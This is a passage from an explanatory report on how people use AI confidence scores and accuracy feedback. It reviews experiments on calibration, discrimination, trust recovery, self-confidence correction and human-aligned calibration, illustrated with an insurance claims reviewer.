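of the time. Following it is the better choice at 65% and at 90%, so a sensible participant would have acted the same way on low scores as on high ones. The stated accuracies of 60% and 90% didn't call for different decisions either, though, and those did change behavior.

More importantly, each participant saw only high confidence scores or only low ones. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a person follows advice with a 95% score more readily than advice with a 55% score when both appear in the same session. Confidence scores are meant to help people make that distinction.

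The experiment can't show whether overall accuracy or case-by-case confidence leads to better decisions. In the second half, the AI was right on 16 of 20 dates (80%) in every group, but the stated accuracy, the observed accuracy and the general level of the scores were each too high or too low, depending on the group. Some participants read that the AI was 90% accurate and then never saw a score above 80%, which should have made them doubt either the stated accuracy or the scores.

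The effects of stated accuracy here are small enough to explain why other researchers have missed them. In a study with fewer than 100 people per group, He and colleagues told people that a loan adviser was 75% accurate and found no significant change in reliance. An experiment needs more than 400 people per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.19.

### When adjusting trust improves decisions

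Zhang and colleagues varied the scores within a session. Each participant predicted the incomes of 40 people, eight from each ten-point band of AI confidence between 50% and 100%. Without scores, participants switched to the AI's answer about equally often in every band. With scores, they switched more often in the top two bands and perhaps slightly less often in the lowest. This pattern held even when they had to hand a case to the AI without seeing its answer. Participants adjusted their trust case by case, but their decisions did not clearly improve, as the first section described.

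A low confidence score helps people only if they are right more often than the AI on the cases that get one. The scores were well calibrated, so the AI should have been right about 55% of the time in the lowest band, then 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%. These average 75%, which matches the AI's measured accuracy. Even in the lowest band, people did worse than the AI on average. Their best policy was therefore to accept the AI's answer in every disagreement, and a low score could only reduce their accuracy, by leading them to keep their own answer.

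High scores can help by persuading people to give up wrong answers, but the benefit is small because people and the AI seldom disagree on easy cases. Suppose that on cases scored above 80% the AI is right 90% of the time and people 80%, with independent mistakes. In 100 such cases, only the AI is right on 18 and only the person on 8. If the score leads people to switch to the AI's answer in an extra 20% of these disagreements, they gain 3.6 right answers and lose 1.6, a net gain of 2. Cases scored above 80% made up two fifths of the total, so overall accuracy would rise by 0.8 points, far too little for an experiment with 72 people to detect.

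The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by training a second version of the AI without marital status, the most informative fact in the profile, and telling these participants that they had information the AI lacked. This made no difference to how often people switched. The advantage was small. Leaving out marital status lowered the AI's accuracy on test cases only from 84% to 83%, presumably because facts such as age and sex carry much of the same information.

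The colored-dot experiment by Li and Steyvers met the condition that the income task did not. Every animation had 150 dots of one color and 100 of each of the other three, so the animations on which the AI was unsure were no harder for people than the rest. A person who was right on 55% of all animations could expect to be right on about 55% of the ones on which the AI was unsure, while an AI with very good discrimination would be wrong on nearly all of them.

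The table compares the accuracy people reached with the accuracy the researchers' formula predicts for an ideal user who is right equally often on every animation. Each prediction uses the group's unaided accuracy as input.

| AI's accuracy | AUC | People alone | Ideal user | People with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 75% | 73% |
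| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People came close to the ideal in every group. They could slightly exceed it because they sometimes know when their own answer is a guess, which the formula ignores. In the income experiment, even perfect use of the confidence scores would have helped little, so the poor result there doesn't mean that people can't use them.

Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, argue for discrimination for similar reasons. They draw on research showing that when two people combine judgments about something they have both seen, good joint decisions depend on each person's confidence being a useful guide to accuracy. They also warn that an AI's high confidence raises people's trust even when its information is wrong. The article proposes a framework for testing this but reports no new data.

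### When confidence points the wrong way

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested that warning in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26% of the puzzles.

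On eight puzzles, the advice was either right and labelled high confidence or wrong and labelled low confidence. People's accuracy on these rose by 20 points after they saw the advice. On seven others, the advice was either right and labelled low confidence or wrong and labelled high confidence, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The remaining five had medium confidence.

The researchers call the first group "calibrated", but they varied something closer to what this report calls discrimination. Even a calibrated system gives low scores to some correct advice, and their classification would count every such case as miscalibrated.

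They also measured two kinds of mistake: giving up a right answer for wrong advice, and keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. Each measure is the ratio of the mistake to the corresponding good choice, so a value above 1 means the mistake was more common.

| | Label fitted the advice | Label was the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer given up for wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Wrong answer kept despite right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |

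Low confidence on right advice did more damage than high confidence on wrong advice. Most people who had a puzzle right kept their answer even against confident wrong advice, but people who had it wrong usually ignored right advice labeled low confidence. Unaided accuracy was near 26%, so people had many more wrong answers to correct than right ones to lose. For a skilled reviewer, who has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, high confidence on wrong advice would do more damage.

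Every participant saw the same mixture of labels, which pointed the right way eight times and the wrong way seven, barely better than chance. The results therefore show how strongly people follow a label they have little reason to believe, not how they would behave after weeks with a system whose labels were always informative or always misleading. The puzzles where the label pointed the right way were also different from the others, and everyone solved them in the same order, so differences in difficulty may account for part of the 18-point gap.

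People rated the advice as slightly more useful when the label fitted (2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues think participants may have sensed the mismatch. But confidence had a larger effect on the ratings (2.48 for high confidence versus 1.87 for low). If the puzzles with fitting labels included more high-confidence advice, that could account for the whole 0.12-point difference.

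### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree on whether confidence scores change behavior and on whether they improve decisions. Their conditions account for much of this.

| Experiment | People alone | AI alone | Payment for accuracy | Own answer before advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan | 51% | 87% | 2 cents per right answer | no |
| Rechkemmer and Yin | 54%, then 63% | 55% or 95%, then 80% | $1 if one random answer was right | yes |
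| Zhang and colleagues | 65% | 75% | 5 cents if right, minus 2 if wrong | yes |
| Li and Steyvers | 55% | 66% or 55% | none, flat $6 | yes |
| Fregosi and colleagues | about 26% | 50% | none mentioned | yes |

Confidence scores changed how often participants switched in the income experiment but not reliably in the speed-dating one. The range of scores is a better explanation for this than the one Rechkemmer and Yin suggest. Someone who sees only scores from 80% up has much less to react to than someone who sees a 55% just after a 95%. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that a score has more influence when it is the only sign of the AI's performance. But scores affected participants in the income experiment even though they learned the AI's accuracy over ten practice cases before the main part and saw after every case whether it had been right.

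Differences in pay don't explain the pattern. Participants in the experiment with the clearest gains from confidence scores received a flat fee, and Yin and colleagues found no significant difference between people who earned 10 cents per correct answer and people who got no bonus. But all these sums are tiny, and nobody's job or health depended on the answers.

The order of the steps might matter more. People who have already committed to an answer have a reason to defend it, and Rechkemmer and Yin note that people whose first answers often match the AI's may come to think it more accurate than it is. Only Lai and Tan showed the advice without asking for an answer first, which may be one reason an accuracy figure alone had such a large effect in their experiment. Their participants were also guessing on a task where the AI was right 87% of the time, and no one has run the same task with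 both orders to separate the two possible causes.

People's use of confidence scores depends on their skill with numbers and their skill at the task. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) studied how people with different levels of mathematical, logical and machine-learning knowledge respond to an AI's recommendations, and Rechkemmer and Yin cite it as evidence that the ability to adjust trust to a confidence score varies with such skills. Skill at the task determines whether a person has anything better to fall back on when the score is low. None of these experiments recruited specialists. An experienced claims reviewer who can phone the claimant and inspect the invoice might benefit from a low score even though the income predictors couldn't, but only if her extra information helps on the claims where the AI is unsure.

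## How feedback on past accuracy changes reliance

A reviewer who sees confidence scores every day can learn how far to trust them, provided someone tells her how earlier advice turned out. Take the earlier system with inflated scores of 99% and 90%, and a reviewer who is right on 75% of claims at either score. The insurer could give her feedback in four ways:

- Outcome feedback, after each case: "The AI was wrong on this claim and you were right."
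- A running summary: "The AI was right on 80 of the last 100 claims."
- A breakdown by confidence level: "Right on 54 of 60 claims at 99%, and on 26 of 40 claims at 90%."
- A direct warning: "This system's scores run about 15 points too high."

With outcome feedback, a claims handler learns mostly from the AI's confident mistakes. Suppose the AI is wrong on one in ten of the claims it scores at 99%, where a calibrated AI would be wrong on one in 100. A mistake at that score is ten times as likely as the score implies, while a right answer is nearly as likely as it implies (90% against 99%). On average, she sees the first mistake on the tenth claim at that score. She also has to remember the outcomes and group them by score herself, and in insurance they arrive weeks after she has forgotten the claim.

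With a running summary, she doesn't have to keep count herself. Large errors in the scores show up quickly. If the scores average 95% but the AI gets only 16 of the first 20 claims right, she can already suspect the scores, because a result that bad would occur only about 1% of the time if they were calibrated. Smaller errors take much longer to detect. If the scores average 80% and the AI is right 70% of the time, the insurer needs about 140 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Even a long-running summary doesn't show which scores she should doubt.

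The breakdown by confidence score lets her read "90%" as 65% and keep her own answer on those claims. But it needs more cases than the other kinds of feedback, because each row needs enough of its own. The AI was right on 26 of the 40 claims in that row, and the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 50% to 78%, which includes her own 75%. The insurer needs about 155 claims in that row, or nearly 400 in all, to have a good chance of showing that the AI is less accurate than she is at that score. She can reasonably act on the 65% before then, since it is the best estimate she has.

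With a direct warning, she doesn't need to see any cases herself because the insurer has already done the counting. The warning should include a number, because if she is told only that the scores "run high", she has to guess how much to subtract.

### Learning to read a distorted score

People can learn a lot from outcome feedback alone if confidence scores sharply separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 trials each. On every trial, participants watched a one-second animation of colored dots, saw the AI's answer about which color was most common and its confidence to the nearest 10%, and judged whether the AI was correct. They then learned whether their judgment was right. Each color had the same number of dots, so participants could rely only on the score and their memory of earlier trials.

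The AI was right half the time for everyone. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four relations between confidence and correctness.

| Scores | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Best switch-point | People's accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Standard" | 73% | 27% | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 75% | 55% | 87% |
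| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 50% | 42% | 69% |

An ideal observer who knew how the AI's confidence scores related to its accuracy could have been right on 97% of trials in any group. People shown overconfident scores accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, about the same as people shown standard scores.

Even the standard scores were not calibrated in the strict sense. On the log-odds scale, which is the scale of the logit, scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves centered on 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. For curves like these,

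true log-odds of being right = (2 / 0.5²) × displayed log-odds = 8 × displayed log-odds

An answer displayed with 60% confidence was therefore right about 96% of the time, and one displayed with 40% confidence about 4% of the time. Participants only had to find the threshold above which the AI was usually right, not the probability that each score corresponded to. Finding a threshold is easier than learning that a score of 90% means a 65% chance of being right. A threshold is enough when the reviewer is choosing between two answers, but not when she has to weigh the cost of an investigation.

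Someone who took the standard scores at face value and accepted every answer above 50% would have been right on about 97% of trials from the start. Participants were right on 62% of the first ten. They probably improved largely by learning that the score was worth using at all.

### The log-odds learning model

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model in which people translate the displayed confidence c into a belief v that the AI is right:

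log-odds(v) = b + w × log-odds(c)

Here b is baseline trust, the log-odds a person gives the AI when its score is 50%, and w is the person's sensitivity to the score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value, someone with w = 0 ignores it, and a negative w means trusting the AI less as its confidence rises. After each trial, the person compares the belief with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both settings:

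new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + β × (g − v) × log-odds(c)

The learning rates α and β control how far one surprise moves the settings, and each can differ between right and wrong answers.

On average, participants began with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. Suppose someone with these settings sees an answer at 70% confidence, which has log-odds of 0.85. The belief has log-odds of 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.85 = 1.18, or 77%. The AI turns out to be wrong, so the surprise is 0 − 0.77 = −0.77. In the group with overconfident scores, the learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity:

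new b = 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.25

new w = 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.77 × 0.85 = 0.66

The next time the AI shows 70%, this person's belief will be 69% instead of 77%. The one mistake also lowers belief at every other score, for example from 65% to 56% when the AI shows 50% and from 89% to 84% when it shows 90%.

In that group, participants lowered their baseline trust mainly after mistakes and raised their sensitivity mainly after right answers, when the learning rate for sensitivity was 0.55. By the last trial, average baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 and average sensitivity had risen to about 2.8. Those averages imply that participants accepted answers with confidence above about 66%, most of the way to the best switch-point of 75%. With underconfident scores, the learning rates showed the opposite pattern, and baseline trust rose to 2.5.

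The model matched people's judgments on 75% of trials. But participants answered only "correct" or "wrong", and the model uses the frequency of those answers as the strength of the belief. If a person thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right and sensibly says "correct" every time, the model represents that person as certain.

Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In this group, 44% of participants were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The people who did learn ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, which means they treated high confidence as a bad sign. The others ended near zero, so they had stopped treating it as a good sign but had not started treating it as a bad one. According to the model, learners adjusted their sensitivity after the AI's mistakes about 30 times as fast as the others did. But the researchers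 had already sorted people by how much they learned, so this difference mostly restates the result.

An insurer should not expect its reviewers to adapt within 50 claims. Scores in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC above 0.99, compared with 0.81 or less for the language models described earlier, so nearly every outcome gave clear evidence of the right threshold. Participants also received feedback immediately and had no judgment of their own to weigh against the AI's.

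### Telling people that the scores are off

Without feedback, most people don't notice that scores are too high or too low. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), participants decided whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered first, then saw the AI's answer and confidence score and could switch. People without help were right on 65% of the photographs, and the AI was right on 70%. The AI's scores averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third, with individual scores within 15 points of the average. The researchers call the 70% version well calibrated because its average score matched the AI's accuracy, but full calibration requires a match at every score.

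Each of the two experiments had 126 participants, 42 per group. Everyone judged ten photographs, answered questions about the AI, and then judged 30 more without feedback. In the first experiment, participants got no feedback on the first ten photographs either. In the second, participants first read a statement that the AI was overconfident, unconfident or well calibrated. After each of the first ten photographs, they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end they saw their own accuracy and the AI's.

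| AI's average score | Help given | Noticed the scores were off | Adopted advice | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | no | – | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | no | 26% | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | no | 29% | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | yes | – | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | yes | 74% | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |
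| 60% | yes | 76% | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |

(The three rates in the middle can't all be shares of the same cases. If people had accepted only 27% of right advice and 28% of wrong advice, they could not have adopted 57% overall. The figures are therefore comparable only within a column.)

Without help, people took the scores at face value. They followed more wrong advice when the scores were too high and rejected more right advice when they were too low. In both cases, the AI improved their accuracy by about five points less than the 70% version did. With help, about three quarters recognized the problem. People with the overconfident AI then followed less wrong advice but rejected more right advice, and their gain in accuracy was not significantly larger than without help (8.0 points against 7.2). For people with the unconfident AI, help made no significant difference to any of these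 results.

The AI's accuracy was 70% throughout, but people who learned that its confidence scores were off also trusted its answers less. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge the AI as they would a colleague, taking overconfidence for arrogance and a lack of confidence for a lack of skill. The wording of the warning may also have caused part of the drop in trust. Participants with the overconfident AI read that it might report 90% confidence and be right only 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was ten. Someone who took 20 points off an average score of 80% would put the AI's accuracy at 60%, below the 65% that people reached alone, and would have good reason to keep their own answer. But the wording can't explain the lower trust in the unconfident AI, because the example in that warning was 70% confidence and 90% accuracy, which should have made people rely on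 it more.

People probably learned very little about the scores from the ten photographs with feedback. An AI with calibrated scores averaging 80% would get seven or fewer out of ten right about one time in three, so a result of seven doesn't show overconfidence. Most of the people who reported noticing the problem were presumably remembering the statement they had read, and about a quarter of those who read it still gave the wrong answer a few minutes later. Everyone in the second experiment got the statement, the outcomes and the summary, so the results don't show which of these caused the distrust. The comparison between help and no help is also between two separate experiments rather than randomly assigned groups.

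If the insurer knows that its scores run ten points too high, it can correct them before the reviewer sees them. The reviewer then doesn't have to adjust the scores, and has no reason to wonder what else is wrong with the system.

### How long a confident mistake lasts

The order in which people see outcomes matters as well as the totals. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to track trust over 60 questions. Participants saw a question, an AI's answer and its confidence, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their decision. They then learned whether they had won. The questions were about invented facts, so participants could not look up the answers.

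In the control group, the AI was right on about 70% of questions, with confidence scores between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Other groups saw the same kind of questions, but starting at question 11, the AI made a short run of mistakes with scores of 70% or more. The table shows what happened after these mistakes.

| Confident mistakes | Earnings per question afterward | Average bet, last 20 questions | Decisions right, last 20 questions |
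|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

The drop in bets after a single mistake could be due to chance. After five mistakes, people still bet 1.5 cents less than the control group even when the AI had been working normally for at least 25 questions, though by then they could tell right answers from wrong ones nearly as well. They were betting on their own decisions about the AI, so a low bet shows that they doubted the confidence score was a good guide, not necessarily that they expected the AI to be wrong.

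The slow recovery, which Dhuliawala and colleagues treat as lasting damage to trust, may partly be a reasonable response to the AI's record. In the normal questions, the AI gave a score above 70% about a quarter of the time and was always right when it did. A participant who tallied the answers with those scores would have counted, on average, about 9 right out of 14 by question 40, including the five mistakes, and about 14 out of 19 by the end. Given that record, a 70% score deserves less trust than it did at question 10. Only someone who knew that the fault had been temporary could safely ignore the mistakes. An insurer that has repaired or replaced its model should therefore tell reviewers when it did so and restart the count of right and wrong answers.

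Low scores on right answers also reduced later earnings. People earned 4.2 cents per question after five right answers with scores between 10% and 40%, compared with 4.0 cents after five confident mistakes and 5.2 cents in the control group. Confident mistakes therefore seem to harm later decisions slightly more. But in the logic-puzzle experiment in the previous section, low confidence on right advice harmed the immediate decision more than high confidence on wrong advice did.

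Mistakes on one kind of question also reduced trust in the AI on other kinds. When the questions mixed trivia and mathematics and the AI made confident mistakes on only one of the two, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. A reviewer who has seen the AI fail badly on theft claims may therefore trust it less on water damage claims, even though it has made no mistakes on those. A record of the AI's accuracy by type of claim would at least let her check how reliable it is on each.

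### What people go by when nobody tells them the outcome

Many organizations never tell the person who made a decision how it turned out. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, ran three randomized experiments on how people rely on a model in that situation. People who had no information about the model's accuracy relied on it more if it tended to agree with them on cases where they felt confident. The influence of agreement changed once they saw the model's overall accuracy.

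Agreement is a reasonable substitute for accuracy if the person's confidence is justified. Suppose the reviewer is right on 90% of the yes-or-no claims she feels sure about, and the AI makes independent mistakes and is right on a share a of them. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

An AI that is right on 95% of these claims will agree with her on 86%, and one that is right on 60% will agree on 58%, so she can easily tell them apart. But if she is right on only 60% of the claims and feels just as sure, the two systems will agree with her on 59% and 52%. Both will look poor to her, and she would need hundreds of claims to tell which is better. An AI that had learned to repeat her mistakes would agree with her more often than either.

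People who see the outcomes can still misjudge the AI's accuracy if they have to keep count in their heads. In Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, 225 people saw the output of a fictitious classifier that sorted sentences by whether the writer wanted a laptop or a jacket. Three versions were each 73% accurate. One made its mistakes on sentences that are easy for people, such as a request for lots of pockets and a hood, another on difficult sentences, and the third on sentences that could fit either product. People thought the classifier was less accurate when its mistakes were on easier sentences. Even a classifier that made no mistakes seemed less accurate when the set included difficult and ambiguous sentences.

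A reviewer who judges the AI by how sensible its mistakes look isn't necessarily wrong. She can catch the AI's failures on easy claims herself, but an AI that fails only on hard claims may be giving her bad advice where she can't check it. Still, her impression of its accuracy will differ from the count of how often it was right, which is a reason to show that count on the screen.

Correcting the AI's mistakes may further lower people's impression of its accuracy. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had 107 people review a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. The system was right on 80% of images in each of three rounds. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones. The researchers expected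 people to remember mistakes better after spending time fixing them.

The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. People who corrected the boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy, but the difference was borderline (p = 0.050), and there was no significant difference in trust. They were more likely to think the system had got worse over time. Estimates also fell between the first round and the third, whether or not people made corrections. Telling people that the system was learning from their corrections made no detectable difference. Honeycutt and colleagues repeated the exercise with a more subjective task, choosing the words that best reveal the topic of a textbook passage. This time, people who made corrections did not rate the system lower, and estimates of its accuracy rose over time although its accuracy hadn't changed.

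### Feedback on the user's own accuracy

The reviewer also needs feedback on her own accuracy, because misjudging it can lead her to choose the wrong answer. Suppose she is 90% sure that a claim is valid and the AI, with a calibrated score, is 80% sure that it isn't. For simplicity, assume that half of such claims are valid and that she and the AI make independent mistakes. Her judgment gives odds of 9 to 1 that the claim is valid, and the AI's gives odds of 4 to 1 against. The combined odds are 9 to 4, or a 69% chance that the claim is valid, so she should keep her answer. But if her record shows that she is right on only 75% of the claims she feels 90% sure about, her judgment gives odds of only 3 to 1. The combined odds are then 3 to 4, or 43%, so she should switch to the AI's answer.

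In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested whether correcting people's self-confidence improves their use of AI advice. In their first study, participants predicted incomes, rated their confidence, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final decision. They made more errors when they were sure of a wrong first answer or unsure of a right one.

A second study, which involved no AI, compared three ways of correcting people's confidence: asking them to think of reasons they might be wrong, asking them to treat the prediction as a bet, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence had matched their accuracy. Thinking of opposing reasons and getting feedback both brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy than doing nothing did. But people found thinking of opposing reasons mentally demanding and liked it less, so feedback is more practical for someone who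 handles claims all day.

In the third study, people whose confidence had been corrected worked with the AI again. They rejected correct advice less often and made better final decisions than people without the correction, but they did not follow wrong advice any less often. This is what we would expect if the correction mainly made overconfident people less sure of themselves, because they would then defer to the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. To reduce both kinds of mistake, they would have to get better at telling which of their own answers were right.

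Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured how much a person's knowledge of their own accuracy matters. They showed 732 participants 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 of the participants also saw an AI's calibrated probability. Nobody got feedback. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and participants knew it was better than the average person but not as good as the best.

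The AI raised accuracy from 65.5% to 72.4%, but 68% of the people who had it did worse than they would have done by copying its answers. On the photographs they judged without the AI, 80% of participants were overconfident, and confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 10.6 points.

The researchers measured each person's calibration by the size of that gap. Among equally accurate people, those whose gap was one standard deviation smaller gained 1.4 points more from the AI. People who were less accurate than average but knew it gained nearly 10 points, while people who were more accurate than average but misjudged themselves gained only about 3. More confident people lost more on photographs where the AI was right, presumably because they overruled it, and less confident people lost more where it was wrong.

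In Caplin and colleagues' study, the gap between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles was 5.8 points without the AI and 3.9 with it. They estimated that the gap would fall to 2.3 if people using the AI also knew their own accuracy perfectly. They projected this from differences between people rather than by training anyone. People who judge themselves well may also be more attentive or better with probabilities, in which case teaching others to judge themselves would help less than the projection implies.

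Training can at least improve people's calibration. Caplin and colleagues cite experiments going back to Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in 1980, and some more recent training took less than an hour. In the older research on human forecasters, feedback about calibration improved calibration more than outcomes alone did. This is probably because single outcomes are hard to learn from, which is also why a breakdown is more useful to a reviewer learning about the AI. If a forecaster says 70% and the event doesn't happen, she can't tell whether she should have said 50% or was unlucky. If she learns that only 55 of her last 100 forecasts at 70% came true, she knows to lower such forecasts.

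The participants who learned to read distorted scores in 50 trials had only outcomes to learn from, but each one was almost decisive. A reviewer's own record is much noisier. If she is right on 75% of the claims she calls 90% certain, she needs about 50 outcomes at that level for a good chance of detecting the difference, and she may make only a few such claims a week.

Feedback may also correct how confident people are overall without making their confidence a better guide to which answers are right. In a 2022 study of perceptual decisions, which Caplin and colleagues cite, Haddara and Rahnev reported that feedback reduced people's bias but left their sensitivity unchanged. For the reviewer, this would be like saying "75% sure" wherever she used to say "90% sure." She would know better when to defer to a confident AI, but would be no better at identifying the claims that she gets right and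 the AI gets wrong.

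## When a calibrated score is not the best one to show

A reviewer can know exactly how accurate she and the AI are and still make worse decisions than she could, because the AI's scores are calibrated only on average. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that the best policy sometimes requires a person to trust a higher score less, even if every score is perfectly calibrated. This can happen when the person already has some of the evidence behind the score.

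Suppose the AI calls 200 claims valid. It gives 80% confidence to the 100 claims with ordinary repair invoices and 60% to the 100 with odd ones. The reviewer spots 80 of the odd invoices and suspects those claims. She also suspects 20 claims with ordinary invoices because the claimants changed their stories on the phone, and the AI has no record of the calls. The table shows how many claims turn out to be valid.

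| | AI: "valid, 80%" | AI: "valid, 60%" | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer not suspicious | 76 of 80 (95%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 88 of 100 |
| Reviewer suspicious | 4 of 20 (20%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 52 of 100 |
| All | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 140 of 200 |

Both scores match the frequencies in the bottom row, and the reviewer's suspicion is also a useful sign. But when she is suspicious, the AI is right on 20% of the claims it scores at 80% and on 60% of those it scores at 60%. The claims scored at 80% have ordinary invoices, so her suspicion comes from the phone call and adds new information. The claims scored at 60% have odd invoices, which cause her suspicion but are already reflected in the score. When she is suspicious, she should therefore overrule the AI if its score is 80% and follow it if its score is 60%.

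That policy gets 76 + 16 + 12 + 48 = 152 of the 200 claims right, or 76%, but hardly anyone would think of it. If she overrules the AI whenever she is suspicious, she gets 136 right. If she always trusts a higher score at least as much as a lower one, her best option is to accept all 200 claims as valid, which gets 140 right.

### Human-alignment and its theorem

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a policy monotone if greater confidence that a claim is valid, whether the AI's or the person's own, never changes the decision from paying to refusing. They think a rational person will follow a monotone policy. Their first theorem is that in infinitely many situations with perfectly calibrated scores, every monotone policy is worse than the best policy. This can happen even when the score is the exact probability that the claim is valid given everything in the AI's data, as in the example.

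Human-alignment rules these situations out. If h is the person's confidence that the claim is valid before seeing the advice, and s is the AI's score for "valid", then whenever h ≤ h′ and s ≤ s′,

P(valid | h, s) ≤ P(valid | h′, s′)

The example breaks this rule because, when the reviewer is suspicious, the chance that the claim is valid falls from 60% at a score of 60% to 20% at a score of 80%. The largest such drop, here 0.40, is the maximum alignment error. A looser version, α-alignment, allows drops of up to α after excluding at most a fraction α/2 of the cases at each level of the person's confidence. Human-aligned calibration means that the scores are both α-aligned and calibrated to within α. Alignment depends only on the order of the scores, so inflated scores can also be aligned.

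The main theorem is that if the scores are α-aligned, some monotone policy falls short of the best policy by at most

α × [u(1,1) − u(0,1) + 1.5 × (u(0,0) − u(1,0))]

Here u(decision, outcome) is the value of a result, with 1 meaning "valid" and 0 meaning "not valid". If a right decision is worth one point and a wrong one nothing, the limit is 2.5α, so with an α of 0.02 the loss is at most five percentage points. There is no loss when alignment is perfect.

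The theorem assumes that there are two possible outcomes and two possible decisions, and that right decisions are worth more than wrong ones. It also assumes that the person wants the highest average value and that their confidence falls into a few ordered levels. It guarantees that a good monotone policy exists, but not that the reviewer will find it. Its limit on the loss is also very loose. In the example, an alignment error of 0.40 leads to a loss of six points, while the formula allows a loss of 100.

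### Calibrating at each level of the person's confidence

Multicalibration over the person's confidence levels, which means calibrating the scores separately among the claims she suspects and those she doesn't, produces human-alignment. If each score matches the real frequency at every level of her confidence, a higher score always means that a valid claim is more likely. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that calibration to within α/2 at every level is enough for α-aligned calibration. In the example, the screen would show "valid, 95%" or "valid, 60%" when she is not suspicious, and "not valid, 80%" or "valid, 60%" when she is. If she followed every score, she would get 152 claims right.

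The simplest method is to sort past claims by the confidence of the reviewer's first judgment and run a separate histogram binning at each level, with equal numbers of claims in each bin. The number of past cases needed grows in proportion to

L / (α² × λ × γ) × log(L / (λ × ξ))

where L is the number of confidence levels, λ is the share of a level's cases in each bin, γ is the share of all cases at the rarest level, and ξ is the accepted risk of missing the target. Halving α alone therefore quadruples the data required. The formula doesn't give an actual count, but a rough one is easy to work out. With five bins and 100 claims in each, ordinary binning takes 500 claims. Four confidence levels take 2,000 if the levels are equally common, and 5,000 if the rarest level makes up only a tenth of the claims. Every one of these claims needs a logged first judgment and a verified outcome.

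The reviewer also has to state her confidence before she sees the score, because the score depends on what she states. The score already includes her opinion, so if she sees "valid, 60%" and lowers it because the invoice looks odd, she counts her suspicion twice. Scores fitted to her colleagues' confidence levels may not suit her, because people can mean different things by "very sure".

### Does alignment improve decisions?

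Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for an effect in existing data from 471 people, who made 15,063 judgments on four tasks: dating paintings, recognizing cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes. However confident people were, they moved further toward an answer when the AI's score for it was higher, as the theory assumes. The researchers then compared how well people and the AI separated "yes" cases from "no" cases. People with AI advice beat the AI alone only on the cities task, which had the best alignment.

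The other tasks fit the theory less well. Alignment was worst for incomes, yet people with advice had an AUC of 79.9%, almost the same as the AI's 80.0%. Alignment was much better for paintings, but people with advice reached 82.0%, below the AI's 86.7%. The tasks differed in many other ways, and the researchers urge caution because they did not vary alignment within a task.

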